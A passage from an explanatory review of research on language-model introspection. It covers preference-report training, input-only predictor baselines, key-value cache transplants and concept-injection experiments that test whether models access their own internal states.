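| The model's existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

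The original models, which hadn't seen the choices, served as a control. If the trained models had kept some of their common-sense preferences, common-sense guesses might have matched their final weights. But the original models' reports hardly correlated with those weights. The trained models also couldn't have reread their choices, because they gave their reports in separate conversations.

The researchers trained each model further by showing it the correct weights for 50 characters, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the two groups. They used the assigned weights as the correct answers, not the ones the model had learned. If they had used the learned weights, the training might have worked by teaching the model to report where it had departed from its assignment, which common sense could help it do. The improvement on characters it hadn't practised on must therefore come from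 expressing or retrieving information about random preferences more accurately.

The last two rows cover 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no weights, so they relied on their own ideas of what each would prefer. The improvement carried over, but common sense was again useful. A model that thinks Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal can choose one and report a high weight for price without observing its own decision. Having an outside observer guess the weights from the character and the attributes would show how much of the 0.7 correlation common sense explains.

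*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) supports this concern. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, and every model with more than 0.6 billion parameters gave reports that were more accurate than chance before learning any of the random preferences. They suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports.

### Stored preferences or a record of a decision?

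General knowledge and the text of the conversation can't explain the results for random preferences. A reader who sees only Macbeth's name and two condos can't know that he dislikes large ones. But the model may have learned this as a fact about Macbeth, just as it learned that Paris is the capital of France. It could then use the fact both to choose and to report, without tracking what it does while choosing. *Self-Interpretability* concedes that the training may simply have disposed the models to report the right weights, without introspection.

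GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from the same choices, so each might be able to report the other's weights about as well as its own. The researchers could check this by comparing each model's reports with the weights the other model used. If each model's reports matched its own weights better, even where both models had departed from the assigned weights, the result would be harder to explain by shared knowledge of the characters.

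A focus report is about a single occasion. If two condos have the same ceiling height, ceiling height can't have influenced the choice between them, however much Macbeth cares about it. A report of his general preferences would miss this. But a model could still infer what influenced the choice by multiplying its stored weight for each attribute by the difference between the condos on that attribute. To rule this out, researchers would have to look for choices in which the model departed from its usual weights, and test whether its report changed too.

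Atkinson and colleagues looked at where in the network the preferences are stored. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices alone, using an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model. After 1,000 training steps, the preference weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned ones, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it used. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to choose well long before it could report accurately, so information that is good enough for decisions isn't necessarily available for reports.

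To find out what had changed, the researchers removed parts of the adapter layer by layer. In the version with accurate reports, the important information was five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the preferences must be stored early enough for the layers that put information into words to use them. A second experiment supports this. Qwen3-14B didn't learn to report accurately when all 40 of its layers could change, but it did much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 could. Training only later layers didn't help, so the smaller number of trainable weights can't explain the improvement.

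The researchers also trained small adapters for single characters on top of the early and late versions of the 32B model, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. They compared 32 pairs, calculating for each adapter how similar the two sets of contributions were, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, models with accurate reports needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to reproduce a given share of the adapter's effect on the other task.

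This is evidence that accurate reports and choices draw on the same stored preferences. A model could also report correctly by another mechanism. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator", but their measure can't reliably identify one because the two groups' scores overlap. The groups also differed in how long the underlying model had trained. In the early version of the model, where training was the same for all 100 characters, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20.

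Shared storage doesn't show whether the model has stored a record of a decision or a fact about a character, because a model would also use a stored fact about Macbeth for both tasks. Another result suggests how inference could contribute. For one training run, the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before answering. Its reports were then fairly accurate even early in training, when its immediate reports were poor. The model may have imagined some choices, noticed which options it preferred, and inferred the weights from those preferences. An outsider who could put the same choices to the model could make the same inference.

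## Can the input text alone account for the reports?

An outside observer can be a very simple program, as long as researchers train it on examples of the right answers. An *input-only predictor* is a classifier trained to predict the correct self-report from only the text, or from the vectors that represent its words before the model processes them. If its predictions are as accurate as the model's reports, the model's accuracy doesn't demonstrate privileged access.

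The predictors in this section read embeddings, the vectors that a transformer looks up for its tokens before its first layer runs. "Bank" has the same embedding in a text about rivers as in one about money, because attention hasn't yet brought in anything from the surrounding words. For a text whose T tokens have the embeddings e₁ to e_T, a linear predictor that reads their average computes

score = v · (e₁ + … + e_T) / T + b

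and chooses between two labels according to whether the score is above zero. Training sets v and b, so each token contributes a fixed number of points (v · e_t). The predictor can't take account of word order, or of anything the model did with the text.

The predictor's simplicity matters because anyone who runs the whole model on the same text can recover any of its internal states. The question is how little computation is enough. A linear predictor needs far less than the model does, so it easily meets the limit that Song and colleagues set for outside methods. Singh and colleagues used such predictors to re-examine two published experiments, one of which comes close to testing focus reports.

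### Labels computed from a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They took sentences from a collection of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's vectors at one layer (h̄) and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction (w):

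a = w · h̄, and the label is 1 if a is above the median, otherwise 0

The model saw a list of sentences with their labels and had to label a new one. The researchers described the label in the prompt as a score of "the activation of your brain" but didn't say how they had calculated it.

They tested a moral direction, which best separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most, ranked from most variation to least. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction and better on early components than on later ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues concluded that language models can monitor some of their activations, and the review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) still presents the result that way.

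But a reader could do the same task without access to the activations. The collection includes the sentence "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and a version with "hated" in place of "loved". After a few examples, the reader could see that one label mostly goes with bad behaviour and label the next sentence accordingly.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, but broke this link by randomly shuffling the moral labels before calculating the direction. The new direction had no moral meaning, but it still gave each sentence a definite label that depended on the model's activations. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

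For the principal components, the researchers trained input-only predictors on the averaged embeddings, using 100 to 400 examples, and compared each predictor with a model that had the same number of examples in its prompt. On the first component, the predictors did as well as the models or better, and the researchers report similar results for other components. The first component may reflect the subject of the sentence or something as simple as its length, but in either case the words are enough to predict the label.

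In other experiments, Li, Xiong and colleagues asked models to shift their activations towards a given label. Aoki and colleagues similarly object that a third party can infer the target from the prompt.

### Remembered or supplied information

The other experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined concerns conflicts like the one in the Tokyo example. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts that contradict a fact they know. One prompt cites the BBC as the source for New York being the French capital, then asks for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it answers. To find out whether "Paris" or "New York" dominates this reasoning, the researchers take an internal vector from one step and one layer, insert it into a separate prompt that begins "Sure,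 I'll tell you about", and let the model continue. They repeat this at several insertion points, and the vector counts towards New York if the name appears in any of the continuations. *Belief Dominance* is the share of vectors that count towards an answer:

BD(answer) = vectors from which the answer can be read / (steps × layers)

Suppose the reasoning has 40 steps and the researchers examine 15 layers, which makes 600 vectors. If "New York" appears for 240 of them and "Paris" for 90, their scores are 0.40 and 0.15.

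The measure partly reflects what determines the answer. When the researchers amplified the internal representation of the answer the model hadn't chosen, the model's preference moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift in preference counted even if the answer stayed the same. A report of Belief Dominance is therefore close to a focus report, since it describes how strongly the remembered and the supplied information figured in the model's processing. However, Belief Dominance doesn't measure information use by removing information.

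For the reporting task, the researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high. The model saw 30 labeled questions, ten from each group, and had to label new questions without answering them. The scores came from earlier runs in which the model had answered the questions. It therefore had no record of the reasoning that the label described, so a correct report was closer to a forecast.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues thought the task had no obvious superficial patterns to exploit. Singh and colleagues tested this with predictors that were given the embeddings of just two names. One version was given the subject of the question and the supplied answer ("France" and "New York"), and the other the remembered answer and the supplied answer ("Paris" and "New York"). Neither was given the rest of the prompt, so nothing in their input indicated that the prompt contained a false claim. The table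 shows accuracy, first on the original mix of labels and then on a test set with equal numbers of each label. Random guessing would score 0.33.

| Who predicts the label | Llama-3-70B, remembered answer | Llama-3-70B, supplied answer | Gemma-3-27B, remembered answer | Gemma-3-27B, supplied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original mix** | | | | |
| The model, from 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
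| Predictor: subject and supplied answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Predictor: both answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| **Equal numbers** | | | | |
| The model, from 30 examples | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Predictor: subject and supplied answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Predictor: both answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The predictors had higher average accuracy than the models in every comparison, though some of the differences were small. Llama's best result was 0.54, for the supplied answer. This fell to 0.39 when the labels were equally common, while the predictors stayed above 0.5. Llama probably benefited from favouring a common label. In a related experiment, it chose "low" for 64% of the questions about the supplied answer.

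Singh and colleagues suspect that the names reveal how well known the facts are. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that a model resists a contradicting document more when the fact appeared often and in a consistent form in its training data. Someone who knows that Paris is famous could then guess that a model will resist a document that contradicts a fact about Paris, which is the learned-prior route. The names may also affect the measurement, if a model produces a familiar name more readily when it continues the separate prompt.

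The predictors learned from 450 examples, while the models were given only 30. This makes the comparison unequal, though it doesn't weaken the evidence that the names contain the information. A predictor trained on 30 examples might do worse than the model, but the model's advantage could come from either general knowledge about famous places or access to its own states. Giving an unrelated language model the same 30 examples would help distinguish these explanations, because it would have the general knowledge but no access to the first model's activations.

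### Where the argument is weak

A successful predictor shows that the text is sufficient, but not that the model relied on it. A model could read its own state correctly even in a task where the words also reveal that state. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these two explanations, but results on the questions that the predictor gets wrong can. If the model uses the same clues as the predictor, it should tend to make the same mistakes on those questions. If it reads its own state, it should do better on them than other readers of the text.

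Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried to rule out pattern matching by changing the model's internal state without changing the text. While the model read the question, they added a vector that represented the supplied answer. Gemma then rated the supplied answer's dominance as "high" for 47% of the factual questions, up from 17%, and the remembered answer's dominance as "low" for 58%, up from 48%. They reasoned that a model relying on patterns in the text would not have changed its reports.

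Singh and colleagues reply that the model might compute its report from the names, and that the added vector would disturb this computation too. A model can only use the name "New York" through the internal vectors that represent it, which the intervention also affects. Adding more of "New York" could have much the same effect as making the name more prominent in the text. The experiment therefore shows that the reports depend on these internal vectors, but any judgement about the text would depend on them too.

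A different objection to the relabelling result is that the task may have been too hard for any learner. Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and the model saw fewer than 500 examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, many directions fit all the examples but give different labels for the next sentence. Even a learner that could read the activations perfectly could not tell which direction the researchers had chosen.

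At a reviewer's suggestion, Singh and colleagues ran the test with enough examples, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that accepts very long prompts. Accuracy was again high for the moral direction and low for the arbitrary one. This answers the objection about the number of examples, but the model may still have been unable to infer an arbitrary combination of thousands of values from a long list of examples. Similarly, people know when they are hungry but probably could not learn to report a random weighted sum of their neurons' activity.

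A fairer baseline is a classifier that reads the target layer directly and learns from the same number of examples. The model's failure is informative only when this classifier succeeds. Li, Xiong and colleagues estimated the best possible performance on their principal components using a classifier with full access to the activations. This classifier did much better than the models, so the activations contained information that the models didn't report. That is stronger evidence of limited access than the failure on shuffled labels.

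Both teams had made fairly cautious claims. In the first version of their paper, Li, Xiong and colleagues say they don't claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those seen in ordinary learning from examples, and in the abstract of the conference version they refer to "a limited degree of metacognition". Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and Mor Geva, another member of that team, shared their data with Singh and colleagues and helped them refine their claims. Singh and colleagues accept that a different version of these tasks might still demonstrate privileged access.

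### An input-only predictor for focus reports

The rule that Zhou and colleagues tested, which credits a user's suggestion whenever it agrees with the answer, already works as an untrained input-only predictor. It scored higher on their measure than any of the eleven frontier models did. For focus reports in general, researchers could train one as follows:

1. Collect many texts with questions and the model's answers, and use removal to measure how much the model depended on each sentence.
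2. Train a predictor to identify the most important sentence from the text, the question and the answer. Useful clues include its position, its length and how many words it shares with the answer.
3. Test the predictor on new texts that don't share a template with the training texts, and separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.
4. Ask the model for its focus reports on the new texts and see how accurate they are where the predictor was wrong.

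This predictor would have more information than most outsiders because it is trained on measurements of the model it describes. It could learn, for example, any tendency the model has to depend on the later of two matching sentences. If the model's own reports are still more accurate in cases where the predictor fails, the model must be using something the predictor doesn't.

However, scoring a model only on the predictor's errors can reward a fixed guess. Suppose 1,000 e-mails each have two deadlines, and the predictor gets 700 right by always naming the later sentence. A model that always names the earlier sentence will get the other 300 right without tracking anything. Averaging the model's accuracy on the 700 with its accuracy on the 300 solves this. The figures below are invented.

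| How the model produces its reports | Accuracy where the predictor is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the later sentence | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always names the earlier sentence | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an imperfect trace of its focus | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |

With two candidate sentences, the average rises above 50% only if the reports contain information about when the predictor is wrong. A model could get this information from a closer reading of the text, for instance by detecting that it usually depends on whichever sentence contains the word "due". Researchers should therefore try stronger predictors and have other language models judge the same e-mails. If the model's score stayed above the scores of all these predictors and other models, that would be evidence for access.

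Mistakes in measuring use would also be concentrated among the predictor's apparent errors. Suppose the predictor is right about 720 of the 1,000 e-mails, but removal points to the wrong sentence in 5% of cases, whether or not the predictor is right. The predictor will then seem wrong about 302 e-mails, including 36 where the measurement is at fault. A model whose reports were perfect would score only 88% on those 302, compared with 95% overall. Repeating the measurements for every e-mail would reduce this problem, but rechecking only the predictor's apparent errors would treat them differently from the other e-mails.

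## Does the report change when the text stays the same?

Even if a model reports its focus more accurately than every outside observer and input-only predictor tested so far, a better observer or predictor might still match it. A *text-fixed intervention* removes this doubt. Researchers change the model's internal state while keeping every word it can read the same, then check whether its report changes.

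Suppose that a conversation exists in two versions with identical words but different internal states, and that the correct report is "sentence 3" for one and "sentence 5" for the other. A reader who sees only the words can't tell the versions apart, so the probability p of guessing "sentence 3" must be the same for both. If the versions are equally common, the reader's accuracy is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

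whatever p is. Skill, general knowledge and experience with the model don't help. Even a fresh copy of the model is a genuine outsider here, because it wouldn't have the altered vectors. A model that is right 80% of the time must be getting information from its internal state.

In response to the experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, Singh and colleagues objected that disturbing a model's internal vectors can change even a report that rests on the text alone. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which part of the model's state researchers change and whether the new report matches the new state.

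### Editing the cache after the answer

Afendulev and colleagues, who devised the Tokyo example, used text-fixed interventions to find out how models report the source of an answer. (These reports distinguish the document from memory, not one part of a document from another.) They considered three hypotheses:

1. The model rereads the document when the source question arrives.
2. The model compares its answer with what it knows. It wouldn't have said "Tokyo" from memory, so "Tokyo" must have come from the document.
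3. The model reads a trace that it left in the key-value cache while it was answering.

The first two are forms of third-person inference. To test all three, the researchers collected 155 facts, such as the capital of a country or who wrote a book, and wrote seven one-sentence documents for each. The documents for each fact all had the same number of tokens, so every later word had the same position in each run. This let the researchers copy a later word's cached vectors from one run to another. They tested two OLMo models and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the four types of document for the question "What is the capital of France?"

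| Document | Expected answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. Between 92% and 100% of runs passed, except for OLMo-3-7B's runs with an irrelevant fact. Only 81% to 82% of those passed, and most of the failures were refusals to answer. The filter ensured that every edit started from a known report, so any change would be due to the edit. Because of the filter, the experiment doesn't measure how often such reports are accurate.

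The first test checked whether a model rereads the document when it reports the source of its answer. The model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's cached vectors or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document, left the vectors for the question and answer alone, and asked the model for the source of its answer. None of the four models changed its report in any eligible run. The models could read the replacement, since they quoted it correctly every time they were asked. In the reverse test, where a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that gave Paris as the capital never changed the report from "knowledge" to "context". When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 98.4% to 100% of "context" reports stayed the same after the edits.

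The table above already counts against the second hypothesis, because the same answer, "Paris", appears with both reports. The researchers tested the hypothesis directly by pairing runs with the same question and answer but different documents. In one run the document supported "Paris", and in the other it was about snow. They copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from the first run (the donor) into the second (the recipient), leaving the recipient's document in place. The model then reported "context" in the recipient run, although the only document there was about snow. Copying in the other direction produced "knowledge", even though the document still gave Paris as the capital.

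In all four models, every eligible report followed the donor. With Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% did. No report changed when the donor had seen the same type of document as the recipient, so copying alone didn't cause the changes.

The model's report can depend on the transplanted vectors even when the text plainly contradicts the report. In another test, the document and the answer both gave Tokyo, and the researchers replaced only the question's vectors with those from a run with a neutral document. Qwen3-8B then reported "knowledge" every time, though in 97.2% of cases it could still find "Tokyo" in the document when asked. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-32B, where 25.8% of reports changed.

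### Where the trace lies

The researchers also transplanted the question's vectors and the answer's vectors separately between runs that had identical answers. The table shows how often the report followed the donor.

| Recipient and donor | Question only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, all pairings | 75–100% | 0–3% | 100% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, irrelevant document, donor with the true fact | 30% | 0% | 100% |
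| OLMo-3.1-32B, document with the true fact, irrelevant donor | 100% | 59% | 100% |

In three of the models, most of the effect came from the question's vectors. A transformer computes most of those vectors before it has chosen any word of the answer, so they can't record how the answer came about, though they could record that the document contained an answer. But the researchers counted everything between the document and the answer as part of the question, including the last token before the answer, where the model picks the answer's first word. The transplanted vectors could therefore also include a record of that choice.

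To isolate the relevant part of the cache, Afendulev and colleagues took the two smaller models and compared the value vectors from runs with supporting and irrelevant documents. The average difference gives a direction d at each layer, separately for the question and the answer, and they added or subtracted a multiple of it:

V′ = V ± α·d

The researchers calculated the direction d from some types of facts, such as capitals, and tested it on others, such as painters. With α = 1, which matches the size of the natural difference, the edit changed between 0% and 42.6% of reports, depending on the model and the document. With α = 3, it changed at least 98.9%. Random directions of the same size changed no reports in Qwen and at most 1.1% in OLMo. In the settings the researchers checked, both models could still repeat their answer and quote the document, so the edit hadn't simply confused them.

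An edit three times its natural size could produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. A further test avoids this by exchanging values that the model had actually computed. If u is the direction scaled to length one, the component of a vector x along u is x·u, and the researchers could replace it with the component of another vector s:

x′ = x + (s·u − x·u)u

For example, if x = (5, 2), s = (1, 7) and u = (1, 0), then x′ = (1, 2), so only the first number changes. The researchers made this exchange in the values and a similar one in the keys that kept each key's length the same. Giving the recipient only the donor's components changed 97.9% of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's. Transplanting everything except those components changed 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's. Withholding a different set of components that made up a similar share of the difference hardly weakened the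 transplant, so the first set accounts for nearly all of the transplant's effect on the report.

### Available or used?

Unlike an irrelevant document, a supporting document contains the answer, and the model may also have used it. The trace could record either fact or both, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate them. The difference matters for documents that state true facts, such as the one about Paris. These documents have no influence on the answer when measured by removing them, so a report of "context" may describe what the document contained rather than what the answer depended on.

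The researchers linked the trace to the choice of source by steering the same value vectors earlier, while the model read the question and wrote its answer. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's answer to the remembered one, although the instructions told the models to follow a relevant document. Steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's the other way, despite an instruction to prefer memory. Steering in random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except for OLMo when the target was the document, where it switched 24%.

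This result is consistent with the trace concerning use, but a signal that only marks a document as relevant could have the same effect. Without that signal, a model would treat the document as irrelevant and answer from memory, even if it meant to follow every relevant document.

In another test, the researchers tried to keep availability constant by using the document about Tokyo throughout and changing only the instruction, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. They then subtracted the effect of the same change of instruction with an irrelevant document. In Qwen, subtracting the resulting direction from the answer's vectors removed 77.3% of "context" reports for true facts and all of them for false ones, but adding it almost never created one. In OLMo, subtracting it removed 30.7% for true facts and 72.1% for false ones, and adding it created "context"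 reports in 23.1% to 37.7% of cases. Because the answers differed, the direction may partly represent the words "Tokyo" and "Paris", and the researchers don't claim to have found a signal that reflects only use of the document.

### An inference made earlier

The transplants rule out the possibility that the model infers the source entirely from the text when asked about it. A model could instead make the inference while answering the original question and store the result. On reading "What is the capital of France?", it might compare the question with the document, conclude that the document answers it, and store that conclusion in the question's vectors. When later asked for the source, it would only have to look up the conclusion.

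A stored conclusion would produce all the results above. The document edits would come too late to affect the comparison, the transplants would carry the donor's conclusion into the recipient, and steering would overwrite the stored conclusion. The mark that van Dort and Heuss found on the word "Uganda" could be such a conclusion.

A student might write "textbook" beside an answer because the textbook was open at the right page. If someone swapped this note with another student's, both would later name the wrong source. The swap would prove that they rely on their notes, but not that the notes were based on anything except which book was open.

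Any reader could have seen the documents, just as anyone else in the room could have seen the book. In the unedited runs that passed the filter, a reader who answers "context" whenever the document addresses the question is right every time, so the model can have no self-advantage. The model and the reader disagree only in the edited runs, where the model has vectors from another conversation and attributes "Paris" to a document about snow. The report therefore depends on a stored state that readers can't see, but in ordinary use that state might contain only what a reader could work out. Afendulev and colleagues allow for such mixtures, since they reject the first two hypotheses only as complete explanations of the report.

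A stored note that the document was relevant would also be too coarse for a focus report. For the e-mail with two deadlines, the note would be the same whichever sentence the model had used.

### Planting a change for the model to notice

Other researchers alter a model's internal state in an arbitrary way and ask whether the model notices. Inference from the text can't help the model detect the change, whether it makes that inference early or late. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection. For example, he obtained a vector for text in capital letters by recording a Claude model's activations on such text and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed one.

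At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey saw no false alarms from any of the production models in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey requires that the internal state influence the report without passing through the model's own output. A model steered towards a concept may start writing about it, notice this after a few sentences, and correctly conclude that something has altered its state, but a reader of those sentences could conclude the same. In Lindsey's successful cases, the model claimed to notice something at the start of its reply, before the injection had affected any words from which the model could have inferred it.

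In another experiment, closer to the question of where an answer came from, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it in the next turn. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's account of its own output depended on its earlier internal state. But the injection made the account false, since the model hadn't chosen the word.

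### Ten positions, one of them altered

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed localisation test. The researchers gave a model a list of ten labelled words and either altered the model's internal state at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to reply with the label of the altered word or with "none". A general tendency to claim that something has changed can't produce the right label. The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model had no earlier output of its own from which to infer the answer.

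To alter the state h at a word, they added a concept vector v of length one, scaled to the size of h:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The position was independent of the text, so no reader could name it more than 10% of the time on average. The table shows the models' accuracy for six ways of labelling the words, using digits, letters or number words, each in normal or shuffled order.

| Model | Correct position, range | Correct position, average | Correct "none", average |
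|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44–65% | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27–72% | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39–84% | 66% | 88% |

Accuracy was well above 10% in every condition, but some models were prone to false alarms. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" for only 13% of the unaltered lists.

These figures describe favourable cases. Zou and colleagues screened each model's English vocabulary for concepts whose injections it could locate, kept the best 300, and tested 100 of those on new word lists. They also chose the layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy. The added vectors were three to six times as large as the states they altered, and ordinary reading may never cause so large a change. None of this helps an outside reader, who would still be limited to 10%, but it means the results don't show how well models detect natural variation in their processing.

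The researchers ran two controls to test simpler explanations. In the first, they replaced one of the ten listed words with the concept's word, without an injection. The models named its position only 1% to 11% of the time, so an out-of-place word isn't enough to produce the accurate reports. In the second, they injected random directions of the same size. The models named the right position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of cases, and claimed a change no more often than when nothing had changed. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected and not just to any large disturbance. But they had selected only the concept vectors for success, so the selection may explain part of the difference.

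### Heads that help to produce the report

Zou and colleagues then found a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, that influence whether the model reports a position at all. Resetting these heads to their outputs from an unaltered run raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama, and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, help select the position.

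The researchers separated the two roles by taking the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the injection position used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the one used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%.

Supplying the router heads' information didn't restore most reports when the gate heads were in their unaltered state. A model can therefore hold information about a change and still answer "none", which would fit Ferrara's finding that a probe can detect alterations the model fails to report. Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. The changes in the gate heads' keys were only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large for the well-located concepts, but the heads' queries responded to them 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. Whether a model reports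 a change may depend more on how its heads respond to the change than on how big it is.

In another test, the researchers changed attention directly. They injected a concept at one position, then forced the router heads to put all their weight on the token just after a different candidate, so the heads' output contained only that token's value. These heads normally attend to that token when the candidate before it is the altered one. Averaged over the six labellings, the models answered as follows.

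| Model | Position the heads were forced to read | Position of the injection | Another position | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36% | 28% | 6% | 31% |

The report changed when attention changed, but this doesn't show that the model was reporting its attention. It was asked where the injection was, and the injection hadn't moved, so redirecting the attention heads made its answer wrong. Similarly, if you turn someone's head towards a different gauge while they are reading out the pressure, they will read out a different number, but they still aren't reporting which way they are facing.

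Attention heads help to produce nearly everything a transformer writes. Redirecting the heads that find the date in an e-mail would probably change the answer to "When is the report due?", but that answer isn't a focus report. For a report to be about attention, the model would have to represent where some heads had been attending, and other parts of the network would have to use that representation to produce the report. The router heads carry information about the word list to the answer. Zou and colleagues didn't ask the models about attention, and their results don't show that anything in the network represents where those heads attend.

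### Questions about another model

Injecting a vector may make a model more likely to say yes to strange questions, whether or not it has noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When only coherent replies are counted, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 54% of trials at its best layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model claimed to detect one in a few dozen trials without an injection.

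The researchers then gave the models a transcript in which someone asks another AI model whether it detects an injected thought, and asked whether that other model had received one. They injected a thought only into the model answering the question, which had no evidence about the other model. For injections at many layers, it said yes about as often as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that claims of detection at those layers may only reflect a bias towards answering "yes" to questions of this form.

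At some earlier layers, the models said yes much more often about themselves than about another model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the models had direct access to their states and weren't inferring the injection. They later became less confident. The question about the other model came with a long transcript, while the question about the model itself was short. When they added the same transcript to the question about the model itself, it also said yes much less often. The difference seemed to come from the length of the prompt rather than from which model the question was about.

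The researchers also asked Qwen a short question about whether another model, called "Chat", had received an injection. Qwen said yes far more often than it had with the long transcript, though often still less than when asked about itself. The remaining gap gives some support to direct access. But the researchers trust that interpretation less than they did before, because the answers varied so much with the wording and the prompt used an unfamiliar conversational role for Chat.

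In answers to other questions, the bias extended even to claims of bodily sensation. At one of the settings with a large gap, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel its hands, after a prompt suggested that a researcher might have given it this sensation. It claimed to detect an injection more often than that.

Even when the models detected an injection, they often couldn't describe it. At their best layers, Qwen and Llama named the right concept in only about 14% and 13% of trials. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The injection may therefore have produced some of the correct names by pushing the word into the reply. Correct names also tended to appear later than wrong ones, which typically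 came about 12 words in. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess.

A bias towards "yes" can't explain the localisation results, since it wouldn't favour the correct position over the other nine. Identifying a location is also closer to reporting focus than naming a concept is. But the model chose from ten labelled positions, one of which had changed drastically. A sentence that a model relies on in an ordinary e-mail may not stand out internally as much.

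### A prompt that resembles an injection

In the original design, every trial with an injection is unusual and every trial without one is normal. A model could therefore succeed by detecting that something is odd, without distinguishing a change to its activations from an odd input. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses a prompt that tells the model it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

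When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections better than chance, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Injection may have been the closest available answer, since the prompt in those trials did interfere with the model. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and chose the injection option too often, while Qwen strongly favoured "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but also failed with three.

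A reader of the prompt could identify the gaslight trials at once. The models had the same text but didn't reliably use it to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues infer that the reports could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection. They add that even success with three options wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states as such, since it might have learned to recognise some by-product of an injection.

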